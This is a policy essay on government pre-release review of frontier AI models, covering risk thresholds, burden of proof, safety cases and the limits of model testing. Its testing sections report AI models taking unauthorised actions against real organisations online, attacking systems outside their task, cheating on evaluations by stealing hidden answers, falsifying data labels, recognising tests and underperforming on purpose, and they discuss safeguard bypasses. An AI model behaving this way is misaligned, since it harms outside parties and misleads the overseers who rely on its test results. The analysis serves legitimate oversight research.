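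American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, a threshold of 50%. The formula gives 50% only when B equals L, so an official who demands that much proof of danger is treating a needless refusal as just as bad as the disaster. In the example, this official would approve a model with a 40% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, accepting an expected loss of $40 billion to keep an expected benefit of $1.2 billion.

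Louis Kaplow, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, makes the same point about licensing in *Burden of Proof* (2012). The 50% rule minimises the total number of errors, which is the right aim only if both kinds of error are equally harmful. He argues that a driving examiner should be much surer of a driver who will carry hazardous substances than of one who wants an ordinary licence.

The cut-off rises when the possible harm is smaller. Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge halt a model over a foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion in damage. If the model's benefits are worth $2 billion, the cut-off for a $1 billion harm is 67%, so the government should have to meet a stricter standard than a civil plaintiff does. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) likewise advises regulators to set lower limits on the probability of graver harms, as aviation authorities do.

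### Where the formula breaks down

Nobody can measure p for a new model. In the example, an estimate of 1% leads to approval and an estimate of 3% leads to refusal, and experts' estimates could easily differ by more than that.

To interpret a test result, a reviewer needs to know how common dangerous models are. Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If 1 model in 100 is dangerous, a flagged model has about a 15% chance of being dangerous, far above the cut-off. If 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance is 1.8%, just below the cut-off, and the reviewer should approve the model despite the flag. Using base rates in court is controversial, but Kaplow argues that ignoring them would do harm when the decision is about future conduct.

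Officials would also struggle to agree on B and L. According to *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, scholars have explored for more than half a century whether decision theory can justify the standard of proof in criminal trials, and they still disagree about how good or bad each trial outcome is.

The formula treats a 2% chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $2 billion. That is reasonable for damage a country can repair, but not for a disaster it might never recover from, where most people would want a margin of safety. When the harm would be permanent, there is also a reason to refuse until there is more evidence, because a reviewer can lift the refusal later.

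Published examples of acceptable risk differ widely. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses a limit of 1 in 10 million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which would put the loss from 1,000 deaths at $13 billion. Weighing costs against benefits would then give that limit only if a year's use of the model were worth about $1,300. The limit makes more sense as a fixed ceiling, like those for aircraft failures. Clymer and colleagues use 0.1% over the whole deployment, which is 10,000 times looser for a deployment of one year. Both numbers are illustrations, and neither group claims to have derived a standard from evidence.

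### Marginal risk

The formula also gives the wrong answer if p includes harm that would happen without the release. So p should include only marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do with other models. Limiting p this way applies the incremental-risk theory of control to the formula.

Suppose the chance of disaster is 5% if the reviewer approves a model and 4.5% if she refuses it, because attackers can use a comparable model that is already available. Refusal prevents half a percentage point of risk, worth $500 million, but gives up nearly $2 billion of benefits. The reviewer should approve the model, even though 5% is well above the cut-off of 2%.

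But the other model also reduces the benefit of the new one. If the other model already provides 90% of what customers would gain, refusing the new one costs them only about $200 million. That is less than the $500 million of risk, so the reviewer should refuse. In June, Anthropic argued that other models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. That argument addressed marginal risk, but a complete comparison would also have included what users could do with Fable 5 that they couldn't do with those models.

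The comparison also depends on whether the other model will stay available. A model with published weights will, but if the model runs only on its developer's servers, the government may be able to restrict it too. In that case its risk isn't a fixed baseline, and treating it as one could let a single mistaken approval justify every similar release that followed.

### The case for making developers show safety

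The threshold and the burden of proof are separate choices. A law could put the burden on the government but require it to show only a 2% chance of disaster. That law would stop more models than one that required developers to show that the chance was below 50%.

Supporters of putting the burden of proof on developers point out that developers hold the weights and training records and employ the people who know the model's weaknesses. If the government had to prove danger, a developer could improve its chances of approval by testing less.

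Critics reply that a developer who bears the burden of proof will produce favourable documents that may contain little evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one company's promise to deploy only with safeguards that had "proven effective". The paper found no such proof and scored the company 10% on that criterion and 0% on outside verification. That is a good argument for independent testing, but it doesn't explain why the public should bear the risk when a developer's documents are poor.

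Fairness is another argument for caution. The developer chooses to create the risk and earns the profits, while most of the people a disaster would hurt had no say. The reply is that outsiders also receive much of the benefit. If officials withhold a model that would have found security holes in a hospital's software, they leave the hospital vulnerable, even though it had no say in the review.

Supporters add that developers can manage the work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps wait for approval. The paper argues that sharing the assessment adds no significant burden, because companies already assess risks before such an expensive project. That is convincing for notification and assessment, but waiting for approval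 is a greater burden because staff and computers may stand idle and customers may go elsewhere.

### The case for making the government show danger

Those who want the government to carry the burden argue that developers can't prove a negative. A developer can show that testers found no way to cause a disaster with its model, but not that no such way exists. Clymer and colleagues set out what a convincing attempt would involve:

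1. Testers list the strategies that users or the model itself could follow to cause a disaster.
2. They design safer tasks that a model would have to master before it could carry out those strategies.
3. They train the model specifically on these tasks and find that it still fails.
4. The developer shows that this training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. It shows that later changes to the model won't supply the missing ability.
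6. It shows that the testers are about as good as real attackers at thinking of strategies.

The last step is particularly difficult because attackers can connect a model to other software in ways the testers never tried. But a regulator need not demand certainty. Nuclear regulators accept "reasonable assurance", and an AI developer could offer similar assurance by showing that its testers had more skill and better access than most attackers. For the most extreme harms, though, the small doubt that remains may still exceed the cut-off.

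Opponents of placing the burden of proof on developers also fear that officials will abuse it. Kaplow notes that a government can concentrate its resources on an opponent, which is a reason to require strong evidence when the government brings a case. Anthropic received the June order while it was fighting the Pentagon in court, and Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who called the order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI".

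A high threshold of proof is a crude protection against favouritism. It shields safe models from vindictive officials, but it also makes it harder for honest officials to block dangerous ones. Officials could still bring strong cases only against companies they dislike. A duty to treat similar models alike, with quick access to a court, would address favouritism more directly.

Competition with China affects both sides of the formula. If refusing an American model helps Chinese developers catch up, the lost benefit is larger than the lost sales. If those developers will soon publish a comparable model, the refusal also prevents less harm. Both points favour approval. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, but still supports mandatory testing. It proposes protecting the lead by denying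 rivals advanced chips and coordinating safety rules among democracies.

The China argument is strongest against long refusals of remote access and weaker against reviewing published weights, which Chinese developers can download. Unpredictable orders may also hurt American companies abroad. Just Security reports that after the June order, the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a nation dependent on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight".

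Small firms have a more practical complaint, since tests, evaluators and lawyers may cost them nearly as much as they cost a large company. The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside Amodei's essay would exempt developers below its revenue and research-spending limits, as well as those whose models took 10²⁵ training operations or fewer. These limits would spare most small firms, but would also have exempted DeepSeek's V3. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may need less computing in future, and suggests that a capability threshold might then make sense.

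Evidence law distinguishes two burdens that a review law could divide between the developer and the government. A party with the burden of production must supply enough evidence to avoid losing by default, while a party with the burden of persuasion must convince the decision-maker. The developer could carry the burden of production, so that a model without proper tests would fail automatically. Once the developer had supplied those tests, the government would have to show that the risk exceeded a low cut-off. This would use the developer's knowledge without requiring it to prove that the model poses no danger. But it would work only if the government employed people who could find dangers the developer had missed or played down.

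### Safety cases

A developer that has to show its model is safe could use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Energy, petrochemical and transport companies used to follow fixed design rules. Safety cases emerged as an alternative after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s raised doubts about whether those rules made companies examine safety thoroughly.

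Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into its scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the arguments convince them. In the paper's sketch, the scope is a model that anyone with a free account can use through an API, and the objective is to stay below the limit of 1 in 10 million per year. The developer argues that the model lacks certain dangerous abilities, citing test results and reports from outside attackers. The developer also allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. If the model improves by more than this, the developer must write a new case.

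Clymer and colleagues expect developers to change their arguments as models become more powerful. At first, a developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe. When that stops being true, the developer can argue that controls around the model prevent one. If the controls might fail, it has to argue that the model reliably behaves as intended. Eventually it may have to rely on AI advisers that people have reason to trust. None of the paper's sixteen detailed examples gets full marks on all three of practicality, strength and suitability for very powerful systems.

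Anthropic defended Fable 5 with a control argument that relied on its classifiers, and Amazon's report challenged that part of the argument. With a written safety case, officials could have seen how much of Anthropic's conclusion depended on the classifiers.

A serious weakness of safety cases is that the party seeking approval writes them. Clymer and colleagues propose that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and that auditors revoke approval if new evidence undermines the safety case. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases create false assurance. They find little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners consider it effective.

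Two years later, the method was still immature. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) asks how developers could apply more consistent criteria for acceptable risk. Without them, two companies could submit equally careful cases for accepting very different levels of risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) draws on safety engineering in other industries to rework existing sketches. Its example is a model that hides its real aims and has skills useful for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

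According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but companies now write under time pressure and can have AI generate a coherent document that nobody fully understands. The paper proposes that the person making the decision sign a statement of what they do and don't understand. Tests would check whether they can explain the safety argument, challenge it and predict what would follow if part of it failed.

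The researchers tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They were able to design the tests, but nobody has run them yet. The method would suit government reviewers as well as developers, since an official who can't explain why a model passed has little basis for approving it.

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei published his essay on 10 June 2026, two days before Commerce stopped Anthropic's models. He writes that the company had favoured disclosure laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and that Mythos Preview had since removed any doubt that they were real. He now wants binding rules modelled on the FAA's.

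Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if it found "unacceptable risks" based on the assessment.

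He doesn't define "unacceptable". Anthropic's framework is only slightly more precise. It would let an agency act if the developer's assessment or an independent evaluation found "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards in place. Officials could interpret "significant" as 2% or as 30%.

The framework is clearer about who bears the burden of proof. An agency could act if the developer failed to publish the required reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little time or access. Missing evidence would therefore count against the developer. If the evidence was complete, the agency could act only if it found the model dangerous.

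Anthropic presents several ways to limit the agency's power. One would bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk, which would protect companies from a hostile official. But if the developer and a lenient evaluator both reported no significant risk, the agency could do nothing, even if its own experts disagreed. Anthropic recognises that companies may seek out lenient evaluators, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

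### Alternatives to a power to block

Some proposals would require tests without letting the tester stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on one such framework, under which CAISI must evaluate models before release, but the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

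De Mooy would also allow release when the time for review runs out. To restrict a model for longer, the government would have to name its legal authority and explain its reasons under a published standard of evidence. She would let reviewers choose intermediate outcomes, such as release with conditions or release to a limited group of users. These options help when the risk is close to the cut-off, because they reduce the possible harm while keeping some of the benefit.

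Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, questions whether release is the right moment for a review. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she warns that commercial pressure could rush such reviews, and that people can misuse or steal a model before its release. She would assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter.

Thierer and others reject prior approval. They argue that licensing delays every developer because a few models might be dangerous, whereas courts can make a company pay for harm after it happens. But compensation can't restore lives, and it may be impossible to tell which model an attacker used. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills in America have so far failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law.

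| Proposal | Who must show what? | Stated threshold | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues | Developer shows safety | Example: 1 in 10 million a year for 1,000 deaths | Reviewers treat the model as unsafe |
| Clymer and colleagues | Developer shows that catastrophe is unlikely | Example: 0.1% over the deployment | Developer has not made its case |
| Anthropic's framework | Developer supplies evidence; agency needs a finding of danger | "Significant risk of catastrophic harm" | Release stands if the assessments were adequate |
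| De Mooy | Government justifies any restriction beyond the deadline | A published standard, with no figure | Release goes ahead |

### Different thresholds for different decisions

The cut-off should vary with what is at stake in each kind of decision. If the developer's ability to shut off remote access reduced the loss in the example from $100 billion to $20 billion, the cut-off would rise from 2% to about 9%. Publishing the weights might double the benefit to $4 billion, because researchers and small companies could adapt the model. But the loss would stay at $100 billion, so the cut-off would be just under 4%.

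Published weights also require a different kind of argument. A control argument fails because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, so developers would mostly have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. One definition of "deploy" in *The Frontier Act* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) covers making a model available for use and for copying. A law can use one term for both kinds of release, but it should not apply the same threshold to them.

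For exports, the threshold should depend on what is transferred and to whom. Refusing foreigners remote access prevents only the harm they would cause. Sending weights to a well-guarded data centre in an allied country mainly adds a risk of theft. In either case, the threshold should not be lower just because the transfer legally counts as an export.

Withdrawing a model usually costs more than refusing to let it launch, because customers have already built their work around it. If the cost rises from $2 billion to $5 billion, the cut-off rises from 2% to nearly 5%. Officials should also have better evidence by then, since they can see how people use the model. But a higher cut-off for withdrawal gives developers a reason to launch quickly and gain customers before anyone objects, which strengthens the case for reviewing the most capable models earlier. Anthropic would restrict models already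 in use only in "extreme cases".

Weak evidence is enough to justify a short emergency order only when the danger is imminent. If the $2 billion of benefits arrives evenly over a year, an 18-day order like the one in June sacrifices only about $100 million. If all the risk of the $100 billion disaster falls within those 18 days, the cut-off drops to about 0.1%. But if the risk is spread evenly over the year, the order prevents only about a twentieth of it, and the cut-off stays near 2%.

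Lutnick's June order had no end date, so Commerce could have kept it in force on whatever evidence it had on the first day. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, a provisional order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The court could then require the stronger evidence that a lasting restriction needs.

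## What model tests can and cannot prove

Most of the evidence for or against releasing a model comes from tests. Reviewers need tests to find out what the model can do with its safeguards off and whether the safeguards hold when people try to get past them.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

In a capability test, testers want the model to do as well as it can, so developers often give them a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse requests, or switch off the classifiers that would block dangerous answers. If the testers used the ordinary product and it refused to write attack code, they would not learn whether it could write code that worked.

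In a safeguard test, the testers leave the protections on and act as attackers. They also check that harmless requests still get through, because a model that refused everything would otherwise pass. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Astra's protected version refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio wanted refused, compared with 66.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol.

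A single genuine success in testing is enough to prove that a model can do something or that its safeguards can be bypassed. But a reviewer who wants to approve a model usually has to rely on failed attempts, in which the model did not complete the attack or the testers did not get past the safeguards. Failed attempts are weaker evidence, because someone with more time or skill might have succeeded.

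The results of capability tests also determine how much the safeguards matter. An attacker gains little by bypassing safeguards on a model without dangerous skills. If the model has dangerous skills, the case for allowing remote access depends on its safeguards, but they can't justify publishing its weights.

### How an evaluation runs

The developer gives testers access to the model, and testers with less access or time can rule out less. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a research non-profit, received both the final model and a version without the usual refusals, along with the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra for deception.

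Testers set tasks and compare the model's performance with people's. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its short hacking tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks, so its measure of difficulty is least reliable at the level where the newest models perform.

A model can fail a task and then solve it on the next try, so testers repeat each task. They also limit the tokens the model can use per attempt. In April, AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview about five attempts at each of its harder hacking puzzles, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It gave the model ten attempts at a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens each.

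Testers have to read the records of what the model did before they trust a score, because the model may have cheated. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. The testers then write a report, which may go to the developer, the government or the public.

Testing a model without safeguards is also dangerous. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of the runs an AI agent acted without permission against real people and organisations on the live internet. Of the 19 unauthorised actions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers off, took two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A government that wants good evidence about dangerous skills therefore needs a laboratory secure enough to contain the models it tests.

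### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts to take over AISI's simulated company network. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A reviewer could conclude that Mythos Preview can take over a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it a way in, but not that it would beat a defended one, because the test did not penalize actions that would have set off alarms.

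Ten attempts can show that an attack is possible, but they are too few to measure how often it works. If 3 of the 10 succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

This uncertainty makes it hard to rank models. According to AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the network in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for the newer version of Mythos Preview. Luck could easily produce that gap. The second range, a simulated attack on industrial equipment called Cooling Tower, gave better evidence of improvement. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the April version never did.

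The April failure on Cooling Tower also shows how easily a reviewer could misread a test. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so AISI warned that the result didn't necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial systems.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rated Astra's hacking skills "Critical", the top level in its own safety framework, before AISI announced that the model had solved the institute's hardened Zero Energy range. A model can meet that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

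OpenAI's staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts found that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. It also broke through the defences of an operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded from its investigation that Astra met the Critical threshold.

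Irregular, an outside security company, got a less alarming result. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, describes a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra's average success rate on Irregular's long attack scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. A reviewer who had seen only these tests might have placed Astra below the Critical level. OpenAI's successful attacks are stronger evidence than Irregular's failures about whether Astra can ever break a hardened target, but OpenAI has withheld the product names and technical details while the flaws may still be unrepaired. A government could ask to see the attacks repeated.

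AISI also tested whether Astra would attack systems it hadn't been asked to attack. It put the model in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra took part in attacks on outside software suppliers in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

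A reviewer could conclude that clear instructions greatly reduce this behaviour but don't eliminate it. The reviewer could not use either figure to predict what would happen with real customers, who write their own instructions and mostly set other tasks. Other AI models simulated every system that Astra contacted, and Astra sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulation. It might have been more careful with real targets, though AISI's incident with Mythos 5 is a reason not to assume so.

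### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave GPT-5.6 more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon therefore depended on how it scored attempts that involved cheating.

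| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

If a law required a review for every model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would not need one under METR's standard method but would under either alternative.

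None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that stole an answer might have been able to work it out, so 11.3 hours may be too low. But 270 hours is probably too high as a measure of useful work, since most real projects have no hidden answer to steal. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the upper limit in that row exceeds five years of full-time work.

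METR considered none of the figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A reviewer could accept it as an informed opinion, but she would be relying partly on the developer's own numbers.

OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication and could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

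Evaluators can sometimes reach a conclusion despite a wide interval. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Even the top of that range was under six hours, and the model had no major changes in design or training. METR judged it a low-risk improvement on its predecessors.

### The statistics of a clean result

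Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get past a model's safeguards and never succeed. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

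If testers make 3,000 attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and none succeeds, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 0.1%, because at any higher rate they would have had at least a 95% chance of finding a bypass. But a rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 successes in a million attempts, and an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need about 3 million attempts without a bypass to lower the limit to one in a million.

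The limit applies only to the conditions of the test. Apollo asked Astra to label data in a simulated research project. It found no false labels in 20,000 runs where the prompts explained the harm inaccurate data would do. By the formula, the rate under those prompts is probably below 0.015%. In 10,000 runs without the explanation, Astra falsified labels 17 times, a rate of 0.17%, more than ten times that limit.

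Attempts may also be less independent than they look. If testers try 30 techniques 100 times each, and each technique either always works or never does, the 3,000 attempts count as only 30. The upper limit on the share of techniques that work is then about 10%.

Real attackers are a bigger problem for the formula, because they don't pick prompts at random. They learn from each refusal, concentrate on weak points and share what works. In February, AISI described an automated method that generates universal bypasses against the best-defended systems. A low failure rate on a fixed list of prompts can't set a limit on what such a search will find.

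A reviewer learns more from how hard skilled attackers tried than from the number of prompts. OpenAI gave four private companies testing its safeguards more information than ordinary users get, including feedback on which safeguards had blocked a request. None found a bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's automated searches, which could also read the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, found new bypasses that produced help with attack code, and the company added protections against them. A reviewer could conclude from these results that finding a bypass takes considerable effort, but not that no bypasses remain.

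### When a test finds no dangerous capability

A model may fail a test because the testers didn't draw out its full ability, a problem called under-elicitation. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its short hacking tasks so that it can compare new models with old ones. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of the six longest tasks. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved it every time.

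A reviewer can check for this problem by looking at how the score changes with the budget. If the score has levelled off, a larger budget probably won't help the model. If it is still rising when the testers stop, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens on the simulated network, so AISI expected a larger budget to produce better results. Clymer and colleagues propose another check, which is to train the model on the dangerous task.

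The threshold for danger can be as uncertain as the score. OpenAI tested whether Astra could predict how small changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, below the company's provisional danger threshold of 0.60. OpenAI set that threshold after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says choosing one was difficult. The score supports approval only if the reviewer trusts both the threshold and the use of a harmless protein as a stand-in for dangerous design work.

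High scores can mislead too. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspects the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used another published flaw from memory. OpenAI built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

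### When a model recognises the test

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo found references to being evaluated in Astra's reasoning in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about the model's conduct, because the model was so often aware of being evaluated and there was so little time for testing.

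A model's awareness that it is being tested affects tests of behaviour most. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested may behave worse with customers, while one that attacks only targets it knows are fake may look more dangerous than it is. This awareness can also affect capability tests, since a model could fail on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when testers told it to.

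METR expects test results to become harder to interpret as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice, which reassured METR about the company's monitoring. If a later model showed far fewer faults, it might have improved or learned to hide them. METR says testers can't tell which from an ordinary pre-release evaluation and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

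### How much one bypass shows

The dispute over Fable 5 was about how much Amazon's bypass helped an attacker, which depends partly on how broadly the bypass works. OpenAI grades a bypass by first measuring how many of the company's restrictions it defeats. It then checks how capable the model remains, because some bypasses also make a model's answers worse.

Repeatability matters because a bypass that works once in 500 attempts is harder to use, and easier for the developer to notice, than one that works every time. OpenAI asks its outside testers for complete records so that its staff can reproduce their findings. A reviewer could require such records from anyone who reports a bypass, and have a second team try to reproduce it on the current version of the product.

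A reviewer also has to compare the result with what other models can do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. Both models' result of 3 out of 10 on AISI's simulated network supports this argument, but the newer Mythos version's success on Cooling Tower weakens it. Open-weight models are the most useful comparison because nobody can withdraw them. By mid-2026, AISI had found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. A bypass that gives an attacker something new in January may therefore add little by August.

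### Findings that support approval, refusal or neither

No test measures the probability of disaster, which a reviewer would compare with her cut-off. Test results can only raise or lower her estimate of that probability, and some barely change it.

| Finding | What it supports | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, the model fails a wide range of dangerous tasks, even after training on them and with budgets beyond which its score stops rising | Approval, including of published weights | Removing the safeguards would give an attacker little |
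| The model fails the same tasks under a low token limit | Neither | A larger budget might change the result |
| With safeguards off, the model carries out a serious attack that public models can't | Refusal of published weights; neither for remote access | The case for remote access depends on the safeguards |
| Skilled attackers with inside information find no serious bypass | Approval of remote access, if the developer watches for misuse and can shut the model off | Some bypasses probably remain, but they are hard to find |
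| A fixed list of 3,000 prompts produces no bypass | Neither | Real attackers would adapt their prompts |
| A broad, repeatable bypass unlocks dangerous skills that public models lack | Refusal or restricted access until the developer fixes it | The safeguards no longer support the case for release |
| A bypass produces help that other public models already give | Neither | It adds little risk, but the testers may have tried only easy tasks |
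| A model that often recognises tests rarely misbehaves in them | Neither | It may behave differently in real use |

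## Misleading information and how reviewers check it

Model tests can mislead a reviewer even when every reported result is true, because the developer usually decides which results the reviewer sees. Developers run most of the tests on their own models and usually learn of failures and accidents first.

### False statements, omissions and honest errors

A developer makes a false statement if it tells the reviewer that no tester got past a model's safeguards when one did. It misleads by omission if its report is accurate but leaves out something that would change the reviewer's decision, such as a successful attack on last month's version. It tests selectively if it chooses the tests, or the number of attempts, to make the results look good. It discloses late if it gives the reviewer accurate information after she needed it. An honest error is a wrong statement that the developer believed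 with good reason.

An honest error can become an omission if a developer reports a score in good faith, then finds that its scoring software was broken and doesn't tell the reviewer. To decide whether the developer misled her, the reviewer has to find out what its staff knew and when, which she can't learn by testing the model.

The public record may not be enough to settle the matter either. Anthropic didn't mention in its first statement about Amazon's report on Fable 5 that the model had written exploit code, and disclosed this 18 days later. The company may have held the fact back, thought it unimportant, or not yet checked it.

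### When silence gives bad news away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that a seller may be unable to hide bad news by keeping quiet. Suppose five developers each measure their model's risk and get 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Each can show the reviewer its result or say nothing, but can't fake a result. The reviewer knows the five figures but not which developer has which.

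1. If all five say nothing, she assumes the average, 3%, for each of them.
2. The developers with 1% and 2% look better if they show their results, so they do.
3. She now assumes an average of 4% for the other three, so the developer with 3% shows its result.
4. The average for the last two is 4.5%, so the developer with 4% shows its result as well.
5. Only the developer with 5% is still silent, and she can work out its result.

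This works only if the reviewer knows that every developer has a result, can check that the result is genuine, and is suspicious of any developer who withholds it. Disclosing the result must also cost the developer nothing. In 1985, the accounting scholar Ronald Dye studied what happens when the reviewer can't be sure that a result exists.

Suppose five more developers have never measured their models' risk, which also averages 3%. The developers with 4% and 5% can now stay silent, because the reviewer can't distinguish them from developers that didn't test. The reviewer's best estimate for each of the seven silent developers' models is about 3.4%, which underestimates the risk of the most dangerous model.

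People also tend to be less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. In laboratory games that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin reported in 2021, players with poor results often withheld them, and the players who had to guess those results overestimated them.

If a law requires a particular test, a developer cannot excuse a missing result by saying it never ran the test, so the reviewer can treat the missing result as a bad one. Review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so reviewers can infer much less when a developer declines it. The developer may fear what the agencies will find, or may only want to launch sooner.

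### Choosing a test that will persuade

*Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, considers an applicant that can choose the test but has to report the results truthfully. In their example, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor always wants a conviction. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works, but she convicts all 60 because half of them are guilty.

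An AI developer could do the same with a lenient test. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous and the reviewer refuses any model with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous. Without a test, she would refuse them all. With a perfect test, she would approve the 900 safe ones. Developers would do slightly better with a test that also passes 18 of the dangerous ones. She would approve all 918 models that pass, because each would have a 1.96% chance of being dangerous.

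Looking for lies would not help the reviewer, because there are none, but she could choose the test herself or announce a stricter standard in advance. If she approved only models with less than a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, the most lenient test that could still persuade her would let through 4 dangerous models instead of 18.

*Research and the Approval Process* (2019), by Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani, models how such rules affect testing. The applicant pays for research, and the evidence builds up gradually. If the reviewer approves as soon as the evidence just satisfies her, the applicant stops testing at that point. She can get more research by committing to a stricter standard, but she has to keep to it even when she would rather approve on weaker evidence. If she sets the standard too high, applicants give up, including some with good products. In the model, society does better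 by leaving the decision to the applicant when research is expensive enough.

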